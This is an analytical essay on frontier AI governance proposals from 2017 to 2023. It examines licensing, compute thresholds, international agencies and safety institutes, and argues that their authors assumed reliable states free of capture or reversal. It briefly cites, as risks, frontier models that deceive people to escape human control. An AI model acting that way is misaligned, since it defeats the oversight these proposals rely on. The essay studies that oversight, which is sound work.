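# The assumption of stable, competent states in early frontier AI governance proposals

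## The proposals of 2017 to 2023 and what they asked of governments

Frontier AI governance is policy on the most capable general-purpose AI models, including who may build them, on what terms, and who checks compliance. Its main proposals date from 2017 to 2023. Researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies made most of them, and officials joined in towards the end. Different proposals called for governments to license advanced models, monitor the computing power used for training, found an international agency, build the most powerful systems themselves, or test models through national institutes.

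The proposals vary widely in what they would do to AI companies, but much less in the kind of government they need. Public officials have to understand the technology, apply the same rules to friends and rivals, resist pressure from companies and politicians, and keep doing all this for several years.

### Frontier AI, AGI and compute

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of text, images or code through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. A foundation model is one trained on data so broad that people can adapt the model to many tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include a model that lets a non-expert make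 a new biological weapon and one that escapes human control by deceiving people.

That definition covers models that "could" be dangerous, because Anderljung and colleagues wanted duties to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They left out narrow systems, even harmful ones. Researchers had set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit such a program better.

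Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and it is more distant than frontier models. A frontier model can be dangerous while still well short of AGI. The licensing proposals are mostly about frontier models, while the proposals for a government-led project are about AGI.

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single sum or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. Compute became the measure that laws could use for a fairly dull legal reason. If a duty applies before training, a developer has to be able to tell before training whether the duty applies. Anderljung and colleagues listed this among the requirements for any regulatory definition. Capabilities fail the requirement, since nobody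 can test a model that does not exist yet. The planned ingredients (data, algorithms, compute) pass it, and compute is the only one of them that comes as a single number. A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a language model at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A company that plans 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens can work out on paper that it will need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of this kind, above which a legal duty applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one at 10²⁶, for reporting.

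The number was also attractive because models had improved fairly regularly as developers used more compute, so it gave some indication of capability. It also helped that large amounts of compute are expensive. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in a shorter *Frontier AI Regulation* that summarises the white paper, put the compute cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so rules with a high threshold would affect only a handful of rich companies.

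A compute threshold is still a proxy, and it goes out of date. Anderljung and colleagues called compute an initial way of finding the models that matter, and noted that better data and algorithms can reach the same performance with less of it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, estimated that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, performance that requires 10²⁶ FLOP now will require about 6.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a model with that performance will fall below an unrevised threshold. A legislature therefore cannot set the number permanently. Some office has to keep revising it, which assumes that the office will last and be competent.

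### How the proposals arose

Two of the earliest texts date from July 2017. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward*, published in The New York Times, the psychologist Gary Marcus complained about how universities and companies did AI research. In a passage that the blog post *Gary Marx* reproduces under a misspelling of his name, he wrote that academic labs were too small and that corporate labs kept to narrow problems such as optimising advertisements. He envied physicists for having CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, with its thousands of scientists, billions of dollars and open results. Marcus wanted breakthroughs, and he did not mention danger in that passage.

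The other text was the first draft of a research agenda by Allan Dafoe, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The centre was partly funded by philanthropy, and in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe (2018) thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for their funding. Dafoe (2018) finished the agenda, *AI Governance*, in August 2018. It starts from the possibility of very fast change. He cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave about a 10% chance that AI would outdo all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two, but he warned readers not to treat such forecasts as especially reliable.

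Dafoe's agenda consists mostly of questions, but it sketches four possible bodies for international control, in rising order of strength. The first would set safety standards. The second, which Dafoe compared to the World Trade Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would also check compliance and authorise states to punish violators. The third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would control the dangerous technology and hold a monopoly on it, like the Atomic Development Authority that American planners proposed for nuclear materials in 1946. Dafoe was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who cared about extreme risks, and he did not yet ask any particular government to do anything.

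Between 2019 and 2022 the work became more practical. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a long report that grew out of a workshop in April 2019, addressed the problem that outsiders had no good way to tell whether an AI company was keeping its promises. Its central idea is the verifiable claim, a statement by a developer that others can test against evidence. The report makes ten recommendations, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and a trial in which a lab measures the compute of one project in great detail. Nearly all of them address developers, academics or standards bodies. Only the tenth names government, and it is for funding to give academics the computing power to check industry's claims. The state appears as overseer in a footnote, where Brundage and colleagues say that verification would not be enough by itself,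 and that oversight agencies must also align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield gave the state a larger but still indirect role. Their *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that a government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to AI companies. Each company would have to buy from one of them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the argument, dates the first preprint to December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2. The scheme reduces the technical skill a government needs, but officials must still judge which private regulators deserve a licence and when to take one away.

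In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Clark, who had by then moved to the AI company Anthropic, made the clearest early case for state capacity. They argued that governments kept being surprised by AI because they learned about it by occasionally convening experts. They proposed that governments measure AI continuously, as they do inflation, and do much of the work in-house. Their model was the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which in 2019 had tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. One of the pilot projects they suggested was a running record of who controls the key inputs to AI, including computing resources. They predicted that if governments did nothing, private companies would fund measurement schemes that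 suited their own interests, and the next unpleasant surprise would lead to hurried and badly informed laws.

Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to see anything inside a company that an ordinary customer could not see. Later proposals dropped this limit.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months AI governance had moved from research centres to parliaments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was meant to allow time for policy. Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI governance*, which catalogues proposals up to late 2023, lists what people hoped to do during such a pause: set up outside auditing and certification, regulate access to computing power, establish capable national AI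 agencies, and settle who pays for harm. States would have to do all of this work, and six months is a short time for it.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licences. The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July. It calls for ways to set safety standards, let regulators see what developers are doing, and make developers comply. Seven of its 24 authors had also signed the 2020 report on verifiable claims, which asked for much less. Seven of the 24, including four who had signed the 2020 report, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft among their affiliations. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that readers might suspect a bias towards the companies and called this suspicion "healthy".

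In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States announced national testing bodies that week. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute; the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

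Bengio and colleagues released a first version of their paper shortly before the summit, and *Science* published the final text in May 2024. The paper is typical of what prominent scientists were by then asking for. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern machine learning, along with professors at Chinese, American, British, Canadian and German universities. They want national institutions with strong technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly, and say these will need far more money and talent than almost any existing plan would give them. They want regulators to require registration of frontier systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and to monitor the use of supercomputers. They also want outside auditors to have on-site access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development, whereas Whittlestone and Clark's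 proposal three years earlier covered only what a customer can see.

For models that might escape human control, Bengio and colleagues go further, arguing that governments must be ready to license development, keep AI out of certain roles in society, halt training or release, and require security that would withstand state-backed hackers. They add that national institutions should be able to broker international agreements and partnerships.

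Two features of the paper seem meant to reduce these demands on governments. One is a set of policies that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. The other is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, in which the developer shows that its plans keep risk within acceptable limits. This puts the burden of proof on the company, partly out of doubt that governments can build the necessary expertise quickly. The two features do reduce the demands, but by less than the word "automatically" suggests, because someone must still declare that a milestone has been reached and tell a good safety case from a bad one. The paper accepts the second point, and would have governments set the risk thresholds, employ experts to judge the cases, and hold developers liable for claims that turn out false.

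The request has hardly changed since. *The Closing Window* (2026) still urges governments to require developers to report model capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. It warns that without such reports, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

### Five families of proposal

Maas's catalogue lists dozens of schemes, many of which combine several ideas. Nearly all of those that give governments a leading role fall into five families.

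Licensing requires a developer to get government permission before it trains or releases a model. Altman asked for it in the Senate. Anderljung and colleagues presented it as one option, alongside a supervisory authority that can find and punish violations. They thought the United States or the United Kingdom could naturally go first.

Supporters of compute oversight, including the Harvard researcher and white paper co-author Yonadav Shavit, would use records of chip sales, inspections of data centres and small programs on the chips themselves to detect training runs that break agreed rules. The governments that matter most are those with influence over the chip supply chain. *Advanced AI governance* lists the United States for chip design, Taiwan and South Korea for manufacture, and the Netherlands and Japan for the machines and materials.

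An IAEA-style agency would set standards for AI and send inspectors, roughly as the IAEA does for civil nuclear power. Dafoe outlined the idea in 2018, and OpenAI's leaders called for such a body in May 2023. In a variant proposed by Robert Trager and his colleagues, an International AI Organization would certify whole countries, and its members could refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries. These proposals are aimed at every state with an AI industry, and above all at the great powers.

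A government-led AGI project would take the most dangerous work away from private companies and give it to one state or a group of them. The catalogue lists a "CERN for AI", a Multinational AGI Consortium, a joint American and Chinese project, and an international project with a monopoly on hazardous development. The CERN label comes from Marcus's op-ed, but the purpose has changed almost completely, from speeding up the science through a large public laboratory to controlling hazardous work through a monopoly.

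National safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, usually by agreement with developers and without power to block a release. Officials rather than researchers founded them, first in London and Washington. They come closest to the public office Whittlestone and Clark had wanted, with its own staff who can measure what a model does.

### Four conditions of a reliable state

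All of these schemes need more than statutes. They require a government to meet four conditions, and it can meet some of them without the others.

Capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, through staff, money, information and enforcement. It is the condition the proposals discuss most openly. Bengio and colleagues point to a lack of capacity when they complain that planned institutions will get too little funding and talent, as do Whittlestone and Clark when they say that convening experts is too slow.

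A rule-bound government decides by published rules, gives reasons, and obeys courts and statutes. This matters when a regulator applies the risk levels in the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. They would let a developer release, with safeguards, a general-purpose assistant that can help generate new vaccines but could also, without safeguards, predict pathogens that escape vaccine immunity. If an assistant can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself, the developer should keep it secured and unreleased, and consider deleting it. Many real models would fall somewhere between these two. If the law gives a regulator the final say on such a model's risk level, the decision may be worth billions to a company, and outsiders can see whether it was made on the merits only if there are published criteria, reasons and a right of appeal.

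A regulator is independent if neither the companies it regulates nor the private and political aims of those in power determine its decisions. It may be protected from one of these pressures but highly vulnerable to the other.

Continuity means that policy holds steady through elections, budgets and changes of staff. Frontier regulation needs a lot of it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers repeat a light risk assessment of released models about every three months, and that a model whose risk is uncertain might be labelled "no severe risk" only after about twelve months of monitoring. This requires someone to still be in place to read the later assessments. Governments also need continuity to make credible commitments, which are promises that others can rely on because breaking them would be impossible or would harm whoever made them. For example, a government might promise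 not to punish companies for reporting a dangerous capability in their own models. If the next minister could withdraw that promise, a company's lawyers may well advise it not to report.

A public body can have capacity without independence. A city's food-hygiene office, for example, might have forty trained inspectors, a good laboratory and the legal power to close a kitchen, but one call from the mayor's staff might be enough to spare any restaurant whose owner gave to the mayor's campaign. Hiring twenty more inspectors would not help, because the interference comes after the inspector has written the report.

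### How states fail, and what happens to the schemes

Industry capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Anderljung and colleagues describe how this can happen without bribery. Regulators need expertise from the technological frontier, where private companies work, and rules based on those companies' advice tend to favour them. By this account, frontier AI is more vulnerable to capture than most industries because few people outside the leading developers have ever trained a frontier model.

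In executive capture, a regulator comes to serve the political or private aims of the head of government and those around them. The mayor's telephone call is a small example. This kind of capture may harm or benefit the companies, depending on their relationship with the person in charge.

An erratic state is one whose policy reverses often and unpredictably, whatever its aims. Its officials may be honest, its agencies well staffed, and each decision defensible on its own. A captured regulator, by contrast, can be consistent, favouring the same companies in the same way for twenty years. People who speak loosely of "bad government" tend to confuse these conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A law that fixes a regulator's budget for ten years protects it from a legislature that often changes course, but if the regulator already serves the industry, the law also helps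 preserve the industry's influence.

A scheme run by such a government can fail in three ways. It lapses if it stops operating, as when the new council cuts the hygiene office's budget and nobody inspects. It is distorted if it keeps operating but decides wrongly, as when inspectors make their rounds but let donors with dirty kitchens keep their certificates. It is misused if someone turns its powers to other ends, as when the mayor uses the office to close the café where the opposition meets.

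Erratic government tends to cause lapse, industry capture tends to cause distortion, and executive capture tends to cause either distortion or misuse. But industry influence can also cause lapse, for example when companies that cannot sway a regulator lobby successfully to have it abolished.

The outcomes also differ in how easily outsiders notice them. An agency's closure is easy to see, but distortion is harder to detect because the forms, tests and press releases continue. People go on trusting a certificate that no longer means anything, which for a dangerous model may be worse than having no certificate. The potential for misuse depends on the institution's powers and the information it holds. A licensing authority can stop a company from trading, so whoever controls the authority can pressure the company. A testing institute without power to block a release offers much less opportunity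 for misuse, but it may hold confidential findings about how to misuse a model, and its approval is valuable to a company that wants to sell.

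## Did the authors assume a reliable state?

A natural complaint about these proposals is that their authors took a good government for granted. The complaint is easier to test as an argument with explicit steps:

1. The proposal works only if the government that runs it has a certain property, such as independence from the president's private aims.
2. The authors neither argued that the government would have this property nor planned for a government without it.
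3. The property was likely enough to fail, during the proposal's working life, for the failure to matter.
4. So people who favoured the proposal rated it too highly.

The argument has to be made separately for each property, since authors may defend a government's capacity at length and never mention its continuity. How long a proposal is meant to last also matters. A six-month pause might depend on a single administration, whereas a thirty-year inspection treaty would have to survive seven or eight American presidential elections.

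The argument doesn't require anyone to have been naive. A researcher can write about tyranny in one paper and, in another, propose a licensing office that a dishonest president would interfere with.

### What the proposals needed from government

In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried to list what such proposals assume. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published the study that November. It covers five American texts. OpenAI's October 2023 statement on frontier risk represents industry, and the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues represents academia. "Zero Trust AI Governance", a framework that three advocacy groups released in August 2023, represents civil society. The other two came from politicians: SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and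 a framework on extreme risks that four US senators published in April 2024.

For each text, Narayanan and colleagues asked why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how, then checked how the answers fitted together. A text that gives an office a task and a tool assumes that the office can use the tool. SB 1047, for example, required a state agency to start updating the bill's definition of covered models in 2027, as the science changed. The bill could work only if the agency had people who could follow the science.

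Four of the five proposals depended on a government with enough talent and capacity for technical work such as setting standards. Four also needed outside auditors capable of auditing frontier systems, and four needed developers who could turn general guidance into practice. All five relied on developers, users and government sharing information. The proposals agreed much less about techniques. Preventing the theft of models, watermarking AI output and monitoring compute use each appeared in only two or three of them.

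Narayanan and colleagues doubted that several of these conditions held. They cited research on the shortage of technical talent in the United States, auditors' lack of independence, and poorly scoped audit standards. The first step of the argument is therefore well supported as far as capacity is concerned.

The study's argument does not go much beyond state capacity. Narayanan and colleagues do discuss the political will a government needs to regulate companies that lobby against regulation, and to spend limited money on AI instead of something else. But they never consider a president who uses the regulator for private ends, or a successor who cancels the scheme. This gap is surprising because the study dates from November 2025, ten months after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order and with it the 10²⁶ reporting threshold.

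The method probably explains the gap. Matching offices to tools shows whether an office could do its job but reveals little about whether it would be allowed to. Narayanan and colleagues also left out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their steps, and a plan without a timeline doesn't account for elections. Their tables record an assumption only where a proposal explicitly addresses it, so if all five texts implicitly relied on presidents obeying the law, the tables would not show it.

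They also could not tell whether the authors believed that the conditions already held or expected them to hold later. The difference matters to the charge, because someone who proposes building a competent agency before giving it licensing powers has planned for a government that lacks competence, while someone who proposes only the licensing powers has not. Anderljung and colleagues fall somewhere in between, since their paper offered licensing as an option but also warned of industry capture and scarce expertise.

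### Bad government as a separate subject

Older writing on catastrophic risk was often more pessimistic about states than the critics were, which makes the claim that the authors ignored bad government look weak. The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The totalitarian threat" is an early example. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited.

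In a preview of the chapter on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan observed that the worst regimes of the twentieth century had not lasted long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan worried about a future regime that would not soften in this way. In a passage reproduced on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last a thousand or more. He added that turning to world government to handle global catastrophes could prepare the way for a totalitarian one.

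That warning came fifteen years before the licensing proposals and is close to the criticism made of them. The 5% estimate is less useful. Spread evenly over a thousand years, it comes to about one chance in 2,000 per decade, which is too low to matter much to someone designing a licensing office. But a licensing office can fail without a thousand-year tyranny if just one president wants a favour from an AI company or wants to punish it.

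Dafoe put robust totalitarianism first among four catastrophic risks in his 2018 agenda. He wrote that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and cheap sensors could move power from the public to leaders and leave democracies open to "totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation". Autonomous weapons worried him because they could free dictators from their historical need for soldiers who would obey them. He wanted researchers to work out how to build a government that resists sliding into totalitarianism.

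He also wrote that questions about domestic politics matter less on short timelines, for instance if AGI arrives within ten years. He gave no reason there, though he may have thought that AI would take longer to change a country's form of government. But governments also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The ten years after August 2018 include two American presidential elections, both of which changed the party in the White House.

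*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), drafted between 2016 and 2018, includes political stability among the things to aim for. The paper considers how policy goals should change if machines far more intelligent than people are on the way. Bostrom and colleagues wanted an answer that people of different political views could share, so they described directions of change rather than one ideal. For example, someone who gives economic equality a weight of X today should give it some new weight f_Y(X) in the special circumstances Y of a transition to superintelligence. They called this a "vector field" because it attaches an arrow to each starting point without specifying which one is right.

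Their list of desirable features includes political systems that "maintain stability and order", wise and technically competent people governing the transition, and governments that can decide quickly. They thought the ability to change constitutions fast might even be desirable. They also warned that automated security could let a regime survive without support from the elite or the public.

Bostrom and colleagues wished for stability rather than assuming it, but they did not work out what happens to the rest of their list without it. The ability to rewrite a constitution within weeks is valuable to a wise government facing an emergency, but under a government that wants to stay in power for ever, a slow amendment process may be the only protection people have.

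Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) addressed the most extreme case. He compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn, in which a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. If a cheap method of mass killing became public, some tiny fraction of people would want to use it. Bostrom argued that the only two capacities that could give general protection were policing good enough to stop almost any individual in advance and a global authority that could make every state cooperate.

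To show what such policing might involve, he imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would flag suspicious behaviour, and an official would watch the recording and decide whether to send the police. He calculated that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom wrote that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end for good. Even building the system and leaving it switched off would carry some of this risk. As a partial safeguard, he suggested requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. But he deliberately said little about the downsides, because he thought people knew them well, and he gave no overall verdict. He treated the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing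 and world government, to be weighed against other considerations that he left aside.

The people who thought hardest about advanced AI therefore knew about captured states. They usually treated state capture as a separate risk with its own literature, rather than as a condition under which their other ideas would have to work. The 80,000 Hours reading list, for example, places Dafoe's agenda beside David Althaus and Tobias Baumann's work on malevolent actors, under the heading of totalitarianism. Researchers also wrote a lot about permanent tyranny and rather little about failures like an agency head losing her job for annoying a donor, which a regulator is likely to face first.

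### What critics said

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential. They thought the field rested on moral and empirical assumptions that few people outside it shared, and asked scholars to state these openly. They also warned that exceptional measures against catastrophe can themselves be dangerous, and wanted democratic judgement to play a larger part in assessing risks. Their diagnosis fits the second step of the charge well, but their remedy depends on a working democracy.

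Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, attacked Bostrom's argument more directly in a 2022 essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. He accused Bostrom of assuming that a state with the power to do good would do it. In the discussion below the essay, Tabarrok argued that a government that watched everyone could stay rich and powerful without preventing pandemics, and might even create them to keep its position. He gave the example of farm subsidies, which economists have long known to be wasteful. Almost every country pays them anyway because they benefit a small, politically active group. He thought that better vaccines and protective equipment could address the danger without a surveillance state.

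Several readers thought he had been unfair. One pointed out that Bostrom had called the problem trivial for an *effective* world government, and that "effective" might already mean a government with the right aims. Besides, a solution can be trivial and still not be adopted. The same reader suggested that strong surveillance might be needed only during a dangerous period, and that a properly designed authority would not confuse its own survival with the general good.

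These replies are probably right about what Bostrom wrote, but they concede most of what Tabarrok needed to make his case. If "effective" includes good intentions, the definition assumes the property in dispute, and someone still has to say how likely that property is. A temporary surveillance power also requires a government that will give it up. A promise to do so is about the hardest kind to make credible, because the people who could enforce it are the ones under surveillance.

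Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay in November 2023, a few weeks after the Bletchley summit. He took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, but he also feared that putting one company, government or international body in charge of advanced AI would concentrate power dangerously. He preferred technologies that help people defend themselves without a central authority.

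Tabarrok returned to the subject in 2024 with a general case against AI regulation. In his view, governments will neglect the risk of global catastrophe because most of the damage would fall outside any one country and after the next election, but they have strong reasons to build military AI and to protect organised groups such as copyright holders. He also thought that politicians would redirect even successful campaigns. At the May 2023 hearing where Altman asked for a licensing agency, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's own warning that superhuman machine intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Tabarrok's main precedent was the National Environmental Policy Act, a victory for campaigners around 1970. He argued that its procedures now delay wind and solar farms while some oil, gas and road projects are exempt.

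One reader objected that Biden's commerce secretary had just given Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on catastrophic AI risk, a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. A government that cared only about lobbies and weapons would hardly have done so. This is a reasonable answer to a claim about fixed incentives, but it doesn't address a worry about continuity, because the next commerce secretary could easily undo the appointment.

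Tabarrok's argument is also too sweeping, because governments sometimes do act on slow, worldwide dangers. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely kept their word. His complaint also applies to lawful, steady governments if voters are short-sighted and lobbies are well organised. He writes mostly about interest groups and military rivalry, and says little about erratic policy or a president who takes over a regulator. Judging the risk of either requires looking at what particular governments had recently done.

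### What people could know by 2023

It is fair to judge the authors only on what someone could have read by the end of 2023, not on evidence from 2025. People who called an event unlikely were not necessarily wrong if it then happened, since an event with a 10% probability happens one time in ten.

Much of the evidence on state capacity had come from the pandemic. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in the world for preparedness, but in 2020 both had more deaths per head than most other rich countries. That February the highly respected US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent state laboratories a faulty test for the virus and took about three weeks to fix it. The experts' assessment of capacity had been a poor guide to performance. A government planning to judge frontier AI models would have started with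 far less experience of them than the US and UK governments had of infectious disease.

There was also evidence of executive pressure. In 2020 political appointees pressed the same agency to alter its weekly scientific reports. That October, Trump signed the Schedule F order, which would have made many civil servants in policy jobs easier to dismiss. Biden revoked it within days of taking office, and Trump then promised to bring it back. In April 2023, as a candidate, he said he would put independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission under presidential authority.

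On 6 January 2021, a crowd of President Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. In the preceding weeks, he had pressed state officials and his own vice-president to change the result. These events bear directly on whether a government is bound by rules, because the rule at stake decides who governs.

Policy reversals were common enough to expect without a theory. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and rejoined it within four months, and had abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Britain, the other country that Anderljung and colleagues thought could naturally go first, had three prime ministers in 2022.

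Some of the record suggested that American institutions were reliable. Courts rejected dozens of lawsuits over the 2020 election, state officials refused to change the count, and Congress confirmed the result the night of the Capitol attack. The US drug regulator insisted on two months of safety data for the new Covid vaccines despite White House objections. An American in 2023 could conclude in good faith that institutions had been strained but had still worked, and would work again.

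That conclusion supports some confidence, but it doesn't justify leaving the risks undiscussed. When the licensing white paper appeared in July 2023, the next presidential election was sixteen months away, the polls were close, and the leading Republican candidate was Donald Trump, who had tried to overturn the previous election. A reversal of AI policy within ten years was more likely than not. Nobody could precisely estimate the chance that a president would use a new regulator for his own ends, but a figure under one in ten would have been hard to defend. Of the three outcomes, permanent world tyranny had been written about most but was by far the least likely.

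### How far the defences go

Defenders of the proposals can say that a proposal describes what ought to happen, so poor implementation doesn't make it wrong, just as a prescription is still correct if the pharmacist dispenses the wrong drug. This is a good defence of abstract texts, such as Dafoe's, which offered questions to investigate, and Bostrom's, which offered one consideration among several. It is weaker for a text that names an agency, lists its powers and suggests which country should start, because such a text is partly a prediction that things will go better if someone follows the advice. A doctor who knows that the pharmacist gets one prescription in five wrong should consider prescribing a drug that is less dangerous if mixed up.

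The 2023 proposals also addressed the governments then in office. The Biden administration and Rishi Sunak's government in London were listening, they employed serious people, and both founded testing bodies that year. Authors can reasonably fit advice to the person asking for it. How far this excuses assuming a reliable state depends on how long the measure lasts. A summit or a short pause happens under the government that agrees to it, but a licensing statute passed in 2024 would have gone in 2025, with its powers intact, to whoever won the election. If advisers instead chose a measure that a successor could cancel with a signature, they could expect that to happen, as it did to Biden's executive order after less than fifteen months.

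A further defence is that details come later. Bostrom and colleagues say that concrete proposals are a task for further research and must fit the resources and political constraints of particular actors. That was sensible in 2018, when no legislature was considering a frontier AI law. By May 2023 a chief executive was asking the Senate for a licensing agency, so the details were more or less due. Some of the postponed questions were also more than details. What a captured agency could do depends largely on whether it can block a release and whether a president can dismiss its head. Such features are hard to add later, because by then someone in power benefits from their absence.

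These defences excuse the early, exploratory writing almost completely. They also answer the charge that the 2023 proposals were ignorant, and reduce the proposals' responsibility for what later governments did. The failure to plan for a bad government is harder to excuse, especially in proposals for permanent institutions with strong powers.

### The theory of the second best

The general theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, gives economists a reason to doubt that an imperfect version of a good scheme must be better than nothing. A supporter of licensing who accepts the points above might still make that argument, saying that a competent authority without independence is at least halfway to the ideal of a competent, independent one.

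They considered an economy with n goods, in which F is people's welfare and Φ = 0 describes what the economy can produce. Write Fᵢ for the extra welfare from a little more of good i, and Φᵢ for what that little more costs in production. Welfare is highest when, for every good,

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Φᵢ / Φₙ

so that the relative value of each good equals its relative cost. Now suppose that something, say a monopoly, permanently prevents this equality for good 1. One might expect that the best policy is to keep the rule for all the other goods. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that in general it is not. The rule for the others becomes

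Fᵢ / Fₙ = (Φᵢ + m·Dᵢ) / (Φₙ + m·Dₙ)

Dᵢ measures how a little more of good i affects the condition that has failed, and m measures how much that failure matters. Except in special cases, the new terms do not cancel, so the old rule is wrong for the other goods too. Meeting more of the original conditions therefore does not always improve the outcome.

A polluting monopolist is the usual illustration. A monopoly produces less than it should, so it also pollutes less. Breaking it up removes one of the two defects but may leave everyone worse off.

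The theorem is about markets and applies to institutions only by analogy, but the analogy is close. Competence and enforcement powers are good in a regulator partly because the regulator is independent. Without that independence, a more competent regulator may simply be more effective at handing out favours and punishments. The same problem arises if we read the desirable features listed in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* as separate improvements. The paper expresses hope for a proposal that would do well on all of them, but a real government is more likely to deliver only some, and a feature that would improve safety alongside the others may reduce it without them.

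Some invented numbers show how this affects the choice between schemes. Let doing nothing count as zero, and compare a licensing authority with a simple duty to report:

| Scheme | Value under a reliable government | Value under a captured government |
|---|---:|---:|
| Licensing | +10 | −6 |
| Reporting duty | +4 | −1 |
| No scheme | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability of capture, licensing has an expected value of 10 − 16p and reporting has an expected value of 4 − 5p. Licensing is the best choice when p is below about 55%, reporting is best between about 55% and 80%, and doing nothing is best above 80%. At 70%, the expected value is −1.2 for licensing and +0.5 for reporting, although licensing was easily the best scheme under a reliable government.

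The result depends heavily on how much harm a captured licensing authority would do. If it did ten times as much, at −60, reporting would become a better option than licensing once the probability of capture passed about 9%. A modest risk of capture, of the kind people could already see in 2023, might therefore matter a great deal for a powerful institution and hardly at all for a weak one.

Supporters of strong measures can answer that if unregulated AI could kill billions of people, a reliable licensing authority might be worth +100 or more instead of +10, and it would then make sense to accept a considerable risk of capture. Bostrom similarly wrote that the case for surveillance and global governance grows with the probability that the world is vulnerable. Much of his disagreement with *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is about how much danger a good state would prevent and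 how much a bad one would add.

Lipsey and Lancaster's theory implies that each scheme should be compared with its actual alternatives, under the government likely to run it. It does not show that inaction is safe or support a general rule against government involvement. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that officials measure AI as they measure inflation. An honest government would gain less from this than from a licensing authority, but a dishonest one would also have much less to abuse.

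## Licences to train or release frontier models

Licensing gives a government more power than any other scheme that leaves AI development to private companies. Anderljung and colleagues' white paper contains the fullest early design. They built up to licensing in stages and thought it right only for the most dangerous AI work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. They thought the models of 2023 had not reached that point.

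### How the scheme would work

The scheme starts with standards, because an official can't check a model against a law that only tells companies to be safe. AI researchers, safety and ethics specialists, academics and consumer representatives would work out which tests a developer should run and how it should respond to the results. Developers would try these practices first, and those that worked could become national and international standards. A legislature could later make some compulsory. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that nobody yet had a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and wanted governments to urgently direct money and talent to the problem.

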